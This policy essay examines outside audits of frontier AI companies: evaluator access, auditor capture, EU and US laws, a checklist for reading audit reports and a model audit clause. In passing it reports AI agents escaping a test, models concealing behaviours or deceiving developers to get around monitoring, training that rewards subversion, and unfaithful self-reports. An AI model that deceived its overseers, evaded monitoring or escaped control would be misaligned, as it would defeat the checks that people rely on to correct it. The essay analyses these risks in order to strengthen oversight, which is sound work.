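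An attestation is still a statement by the company under audit. In August, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators reported this along with their own observation that they had noticed no sign of redaction. Their test of completeness was stronger evidence, because they chose the messages at random and traced them themselves. An auditor should report attestations separately from her own checks, and run a similar check on any attestation her conclusion depends on.

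### Evaluators' own minimum conditions

Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of outside evaluators, has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for their credibility. The Forum also publishes a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot. If other assessors do the same, readers will be able to compare contracts without piecing together their terms from announcements and news reports.

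Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes building each assessment around safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follows this design. Readers can then see which claim each piece of evidence supports, and an assessor who runs out of time has to report which claims were not tested.

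Charnock and colleagues ask for more than OpenAI's pilots provide. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and any further information they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week pilot can't offer that, but Anthropic's ongoing arrangement with METR comes closer.

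To give findings weight, they propose that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response, and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. That protects the assessment, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to act on its findings.

### The dispute over employee-level access

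NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of Altman's pledge to give outsiders employee-level access. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors, but did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

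The terms support this criticism. An employee working on alignment can follow an unexpected lead into another project and ask a colleague about it. Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed materials, and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. This difference matters most when an auditor doesn't yet know what she is looking for. The August investigators found the falsified records only after receiving more data than OpenAI first offered.

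Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving external evaluators access equivalent to an employee's. Serious risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and they depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. The paper argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

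Companies have reasons to limit auditors' access. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI says it bases each assessor's access on what the evaluation needs. Charnock and colleagues add that on-site evaluators may accidentally see secrets, that their findings may expose the company to legal risk, and that reviews take up staff time. They suggest separating evaluators from unrelated work, limiting what evaluators can take away, vetting them, and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor.

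Most of these measures control what information leaves the building. The company can use them without restricting what a vetted evaluator sees inside, which weakens the case for narrow access. Limits on access are easier to justify for material that has no bearing on the claim being audited. If the claim is that training didn't reward subversion, the training data and reward code clearly bear on it, however sensitive they are.

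OpenAI can fairly reply that these are pilots. It intends to do a more complete assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though the details aren't final. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations, and he hopes they will lead to what Altman promised. Readers can judge the pledge by whether later agreements remove the current limits.

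### The risk of capture

An auditor becomes captured when she starts to serve the interests of the company she examines. Payment can cause this, and the METR and Transluce arrangements remove that risk by excluding fees. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. But an evaluator who takes no money still depends on the company for access, which the company can decline to renew if it dislikes a report.

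In the August report, METR acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh account might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and there is no reason to think it hid a finding, but it may have softened the report's tone and emphasis.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. The essay also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

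The objection about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Staffing is easier to fix, and METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Social ties are harder to avoid because few people understand these systems and they often know one another. It helps to disclose those ties and to have a second team with different ties examine the same evidence.

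Commercial ties need the same disclosure. Mowshowitz relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may suggest independence, but a firm that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### A few deep audits or many shallow ones

Deep audits take up much of the time of a small pool of evaluators. Six evaluators working for four months spend about 104 person-weeks, enough for roughly 35 reviews the size of METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues estimate several million dollars a year for their upper AI Assurance Levels, and at that price few companies would receive a deep audit.

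Auditors can be more likely to find a problem by reviewing many training runs lightly than by auditing one in depth. Suppose a company has 20 training runs, and one of them rewarded deception. Auditors who examine one run in depth, chosen at random, have at most a 5% chance of finding the problem. If they instead review all 20 lightly, and each review has a 30% chance of catching the problem when it is there, they find it 30% of the time. The light reviews do better whenever each has more than a 5% chance of catching the problem.

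A light review probably beats that figure easily when it looks for a missing document or an unmonitored system. It may not when it looks for a behaviour that the model conceals, since auditors have failed to find behaviours planted by experimenters even after weeks of work. Many light reviews of the wrong kind would then give the company a long list of clean reports that tell the public very little.

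The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks the run at random. If the company picks it, the company can steer the deep audit away from problems, perhaps without meaning to. The two approaches therefore work best together. The auditor can check every run lightly and select a few for deep audits, some because of what the light checks found and some at random. Unannounced visits, an option Charnock and colleagues discuss, would make it harder for the company to prepare a particular run for inspection.

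Light checks need to be repeatable for readers to compare companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### A checklist for reading an audit report

Readers can use these questions to decide how far to trust a report's conclusions. If the report leaves one unanswered, they should assume the less favourable answer.

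1. **Who chose the questions, and which ones did the company exclude?** Treat an excluded question as open, even if the rest of the report is reassuring.
2. **Which models and dates does it cover?** A report on released models gives little evidence about internal ones.
3. **Who selected the records, and did the auditor test whether they were complete?** A random sample that she traced herself is better evidence than the company's assurance.
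4. **Could the system under audit have altered the records?** If so, look for a comparison with logs that it couldn't reach.
5. **Could the auditor experiment on the model in question?** If she could only read records, treat her account of causes as a well-informed hypothesis.
6. **Who did the analysis?** If an AI model did, check whether it was related to the system under audit and how much of its work people verified.
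7. **What access did the auditor request and not receive?** A refusal matters most when the missing material could have overturned a conclusion.
8. **Which findings depend on statements by the company or its staff?** Separate what the auditor observed from what the company attested to and what it declined to attest to.
9. **What could the company redact, and do the conclusions depend on what it removed?** The auditor should answer the second part herself.
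10. **Who paid, in money or in kind, and who can end the auditor's access?** Look also for equity, job prospects, possible acquisitions and close personal ties.
11. **Who received the full findings, when, and who has to respond?** A company that had the findings for months should be able to show what it changed.

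## Laws and public commitments on audit access

A company that gives an auditor access by contract can decline to renew it, whereas a law can compel access even from companies that would never have agreed to it. Such rules can be compared by who may look, what they may look at, what triggers the right to look, how the rule protects secrets, and what consequences a company faces for refusing.

Most laws on the most capable models include little about access. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, identifies four common elements in state and international rules: a written safety framework, public disclosure of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A company can do all four without giving outsiders any access to its models.

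### The EU's power to request information and test models

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit power now in force to access general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require a provider to provide its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but this wording seems broad enough to cover an interface that returns activations.

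The AI Office can start an evaluation if the information it obtained under Article 91 doesn't settle whether the provider complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, and request only what they strictly need. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

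The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how far they apply inside a company. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market, although this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A research model that a company never intends to release could therefore fall outside the Act, even if its agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July. A regulator would have to argue that the exclusion stopped covering the test once the agents escaped.

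The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about what evaluators need. Providers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, output scores, written reasoning and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also commit to bringing in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

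The words "as appropriate" give the provider considerable discretion. An evaluator who wants activations has to persuade the company that her test needs them, and the Code gives her no right to them that she can enforce herself. The Code also partly protects the secrecy of tests that outside evaluators run after a model's release. Signatories agree not to train on those evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which prevents the most direct way of spoiling a test. They can still store and analyse the results to assess and reduce risk, so they learn what the test was.

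### Audits and inspections of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the auditor gets access to all relevant data and the company's premises, and answers to oral or written questions. The auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

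Article 69 gives the Commission separate powers of inspection. Its officials can enter premises, copy records, seal rooms, and require explanations of algorithms and data handling, and they can bring outside experts. Unlike the annual audits, these inspections happen only when the Commission decides to look into a possible problem.

A company that refuses an inspection or gives misleading answers faces a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it cooperates. Breaching the Act's main duties, which include submitting to the audit, can bring a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

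This is a good model for access because the auditor doesn't need to negotiate for each document. It's a less useful model for causal evidence because the audit checks whether the platform met its duties, such as assessing the risks of its recommendation system. An auditor can often determine that from documents, interviews and tests of outputs.

### Explaining a decision when the company claims trade secrets

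The ruling closest to the loan audit concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had done the check, how it had reached that result, and the firm cited trade secrecy. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice interpreted her right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

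The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula doesn't meet this duty because the person couldn't use it, but the company might meet it by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Auditors make the same comparison when they test matched inputs, so a bank could meet much of the duty with black-box tests on the applicant's own file.

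The Court also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation and decides how much the person may see. Violating people's rights under the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

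Only the person affected by a decision can use the ruling, and only if the decision was automated and had a significant effect on her. An applicant can learn that a lower debt would have reversed her refusal, but she can't learn from her own file that the model treats Dockside worse than Hillside.

### An audit duty that output statistics can meet

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies the statistics for a bias audit and little else. An employer can't use a covered hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

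The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool. The auditor doesn't need to find out why the ratio is low. She can meet the requirements with historical selection records, without querying the tool.

Compliance appears to have been poor. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

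The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) then examined the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Penalties start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts separately.

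Output statistics are still the right evidence for claims about average selection rates. The law's main weakness is that employers decide in private whether it applies to their tools. A better rule would make employers register every tool that scores applicants, including those they consider exempt, so that the city could check the exemptions.

### What California and New York require companies to disclose

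California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and when they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report how much outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

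SB 53 doesn't require a company to use an outside evaluator, and it gives evaluators no right of access. A company that used none can comply by disclosing that fact. Any company can redact trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes the redactions and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of these incidents is fairly narrow. An analysis from the California State Assembly includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, but under the enacted law, such access and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic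 risk.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't require independent audits either. A New York State Senate bill would go further by having a state office accredit verifiers and set the level of access that large developers must give them. The office could also bar verifiers' staff from taking jobs with those developers for a period after leaving.

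### State laws on outside auditors

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring developers of the most capable models to undergo an independent audit every year. The law, SB 315, also sets rules for the audit on access, record-keeping and publishing the results. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026) calls this audit the foundation of the Act.

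California and Virginia have started with measures on AI auditors, none of which compels a developer to give these auditors access. California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, the usual term in these laws for licensed private auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law.

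A registry could help readers identify conflicts of interest, but the ban could be too broad. If "audit" includes a researcher's tests of a public chatbot for bias, the ban would restrict the one kind of audit that doesn't need the company's permission. The state could avoid this by limiting the ban to people who sell audits or certify compliance.

### The White House Accord and voluntary federal testing

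On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
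3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks saw it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

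Only the third layer matters for access, and the Accord gives no details about it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter accreditation, but the Accord does omit these rules. It also doesn't specify what the auditor may see, so one company could keep its promise by opening its training records and another by answering a questionnaire.

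The government has since added some pressure to keep the promise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. A hiring deadline doesn't determine what the auditors can examine.

Federal officials also test models themselves under voluntary agreements. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026) records agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Center (CAISI) has better access than most outside evaluators because it can evaluate models before and after release, and companies may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

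The public can't assess the wider federal arrangement because the administration hasn't published the framework that governs it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it is therefore unclear which models the framework covers and who may read it. A group of advocates including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged the president to release it in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The administration could publish the framework without exposing any model's secrets, since rules about access reveal little about what inspectors find.

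### Three bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, none of the three main federal bills is law. The FRONTIER Act is a revised version of a bill from July, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff has just announced the MONITOR Act in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

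*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a close reading of FRONTIER's July text, explains that large developers would need an annual independent audit, and roughly the five largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that this verifier would see unredacted material. The public would see less, which is a sensible way to protect secrets without hiding them from the verifier. Breaches of the reporting duties could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

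The July bill gave the government itself much weaker means of getting information. Officials could not have subpoenaed records or demanded documents after an incident, so they would have depended on what the developer chose to disclose. Yet the Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model, including its internal use, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Without the power to investigate, the Secretary would probably have acted too late or on poor evidence.

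That version would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including Illinois's audit requirement. The revised version drops that provision and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company that refused access could therefore expect to be unable to sell its model, a stronger penalty than most fines.

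SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses an immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Testing before internal deployment is the draft's most valuable access provision, because it covers models the public never sees. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

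| Instrument | Who may look | At what | Trigger | Protection for secrets | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | Insufficient information, or a suspected systemic risk | Officials' duty of confidentiality | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act audit | An independent auditor whom the platform pays | All relevant data and premises; staff answers | Every year | Professional secrecy; redacted public report | Up to 6% of turnover |
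| Digital Services Act inspection | The Commission and accompanying experts | Premises, records, algorithms | The Commission's decision | Officials' duty of confidentiality | Up to 1% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | The person affected; an authority or court if the company claims secrecy | The procedure actually applied to her data | Her request | An authority or court weighs the claim | Up to 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher |
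| Local Law 144 | An independent auditor whom the employer or vendor hires | Selection or scoring rates | Use of a covered tool | The employer publishes only a summary | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
| SB 53 | No outside auditor; the state receives reports | Frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | Release, incident or regular deadline | Redaction, with reasons | Up to $1 million per violation for failing to report |
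| White House Accord | An auditor whom the company chooses | Whether controls work | None specified | Left to the contract | None |
| FRONTIER, July text | A licensed verifier, for about five companies | Unredacted safety material | Continuous | Redacted public versions | The regulator's enforcement powers |

### Choosing between the options

Disclosure laws are the cheapest option, and they can cover every developer at once without needing enough qualified auditors. They also give outsiders something to check. If a company publishes a promise to test each model before internal use, a whistleblower can point to a model it didn't test. But the company writes the account, so disclosure alone can show what it has promised but not whether it has kept the promise. A reader who can't examine the model or the records also has little chance of spotting a false claim about what causes the model's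 behavior.

A large advantage of voluntary access is speed. METR's team started work at Anthropic within weeks of Amodei's pledge, while SAFE AI would take 18 months to impose most of its duties. Companies can also try forms of access that no legislator has thought of and find out which ones work. But they can stop granting access, which makes voluntary arrangements a poor way to examine a company with something to hide. ARI (2026), a coalition letter to Senate leaders, argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and called for mandatory, independent audits. In the OpenAI pilots, for example, the company decides which requests for more material to grant.

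Mandatory private audits would keep much of the flexibility, but companies could no longer refuse them. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in law because best practice changes quickly. Fathom, which promotes this approach, wants verifiers to compete and to be held accountable for real-world outcomes. The Transparency Coalition points to financial auditing, where Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts.

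The Enron example also supports the other side, because the auditor faced consequences for its failure only after investors had lost their money. Developers who choose and pay their verifiers will be tempted to pick lenient ones, and catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are lenient. Suppose a careful verifier's clients cause a catastrophe once in 50 years on average, and a careless one's once in 20. The chance of a clean record after ten years is about 82% for the careful verifier and 61% for the careless one, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a verifier is careful. A regulator could learn more by testing verifiers on models with planted faults, and it could publish how many each one finds. It should also assign verifiers to companies, or at least rotate them.

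Government inspectors don't depend on the company for fees or for permission to return. They can compel evidence, and they can handle classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that a private firm can't. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that reliable evaluations are notoriously hard to build, and a government office is unlikely to pay enough to attract many of the people who can build them. Inspectors also answer to politicians. Under the July FRONTIER text, the official in charge would have had no fixed term, no Senate confirmation and no appropriated budget. If the inspectors' framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether they treat a president's friends and critics alike.

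Access triggered by an incident is the easiest to justify to a company, because something has already gone wrong and the investigators know what to look for. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends copying aviation, which has a confidential channel for reporting near misses and a separate board that can demand evidence after a crash. It contrasts this with the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power or basis in statute. That board produced a respected investigation of a break-in at Microsoft, but the government dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of another investigation.

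An incident rule gives auditors access only after the harm has happened. It also gives companies a reason to avoid detecting incidents, or to train a model until it misbehaves only where nobody is watching. Evidence also disappears quickly. METR's investigators couldn't experiment on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had already deactivated it. An incident rule therefore needs to require companies to preserve a sealed copy of the model, its settings and its logs, even if they must switch the model off for safety.

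These options work better together. To check thousands of lenders for bias, legislators could reasonably require private audits with black-box access and a representative sample of applications, and let a regulator step in when the results don't make sense. For the few companies building the most capable models, private auditors alone aren't enough. A government body should be able to compel these companies to provide whatever the auditor couldn't get, both before release and after an incident.

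The size of the penalty matters in both cases. If a company expects an unfavourable finding to cost it $50 million, it saves money by refusing and paying a single $1 million fine. If the fine is $1 million a day, refusing costs more than the finding after 50 days.

### Evidence about causes and self-reports

None of these instruments requires auditors to establish the internal cause of a model's behaviour or anyone to measure how accurate its self-reports are. Some allow the access needed to do so. An evaluator might alter a model's activations under Article 92, or read its raw reasoning under the Code of Practice, but could complete either evaluation without taking those steps. The Code lists transparency into written reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but doesn't specify how faithful that reasoning must be.

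The Dun & Bradstreet ruling comes closest, because it requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied, not just give a plausible explanation. Suppose a bank asks its language model why it refused an applicant and forwards the answer, which cites debt and omits the postcode. If changing the postcode would have reversed the decision, the bank has probably failed to meet the Court's standard, even if its staff sincerely believed the model. But the ruling doesn't specify how the bank should check the model's answer, and an applicant who receives a convincing false explanation has no obvious reason to complain.

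SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text both count a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident. To decide whether a false statement was deception, the developer needs evidence that the model internally represented the truth and that this representation affected what it wrote. A developer that relies on the model's written reasoning could miss the incidents that matter most. Neither text sets a standard of evidence, so two developers with identical logs could disagree about whether they have to report.

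The access a law requires should depend on the claim being audited. Requiring white-box evidence for every claim would make a simple bias audit needlessly expensive.

### An example clause

The following clause could go into a statute, a regulation or a contract. In a contract, the parties would name an arbitrator instead of the regulator.

1. **Claims.** Before the audit, the company states each claim in a form that evidence could contradict. The auditor states in writing what evidence would contradict it.
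2. **Access.** The company gives the auditor the least access that could reveal that evidence. If the results leave the claim unsettled, she may require more access and must explain why she needs it.
3. **Causes.** If a claim concerns a cause inside the model, the company lets the auditor read and alter the activations of the version in use. If it concerns training, the company provides the reward code, scored examples and relevant checkpoints.
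4. **Self-reports.** Nobody may use a model's statements or written reasoning as evidence that a factor had no effect, unless the auditor has measured how often that version reports factors of the same kind when they matter and when they don't.
5. **Secrets.** The company may choose how to protect its secrets, provided that the auditor can still obtain the evidence and keep her tests private. If they disagree, the regulator examines the disputed material and decides within ten working days.
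6. **Preservation.** The company keeps the audited version, its settings and its logs until the auditor has reported, and for a year after any incident.
7. **Refusal.** If the company withholds access that this clause requires, the auditor reports the claim as unverified. The company may not repeat the claim to customers or officials, and it pays a daily penalty set as a share of its turnover.
8. **Publication.** The auditor publishes each claim, the access she requested and received, her conclusion, and the category of anything the company redacted.

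Paragraph 2 entitles the auditor only to black-box access and a sample of the files to check the bank's claim about its approval gap. Paragraphs 2 and 3 both apply to the bank's claim that debt counted only as a measure of affordability. The bank could comply with both paragraphs without giving her a copy of the weights.

Paragraph 2 extends the approach of Article 92, under which the AI Office can test a model when documents don't settle the question. Paragraph 5 follows the Dun & Bradstreet ruling by sending disputes over secrecy to someone other than the company. The main addition is paragraph 4, which prevents a bank from using the absence of postcodes from its model's explanations as proof that postcodes don't affect the model's decisions.

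A company could try to escape the clause by claiming very little, because a lender that never mentions postcodes has no claim about postcodes to audit. Legislators therefore need to list the claims that each kind of company must make, such as a maximum approval gap for lenders, or a statement from frontier developers on whether any training reward depended on what a model wrote in its reasoning. They would have to update the list as new risks appear, which is easier by regulation than by statute.

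The clause could also punish a cooperative company for the limits of current methods. If a developer gives an auditor everything she asks for and she still can't rule out a hidden objective, she should report the claim as unverified, but the law shouldn't penalize the developer, because it hasn't refused anything. The law should have a named official, not the auditor, decide whether the developer may still release the model.
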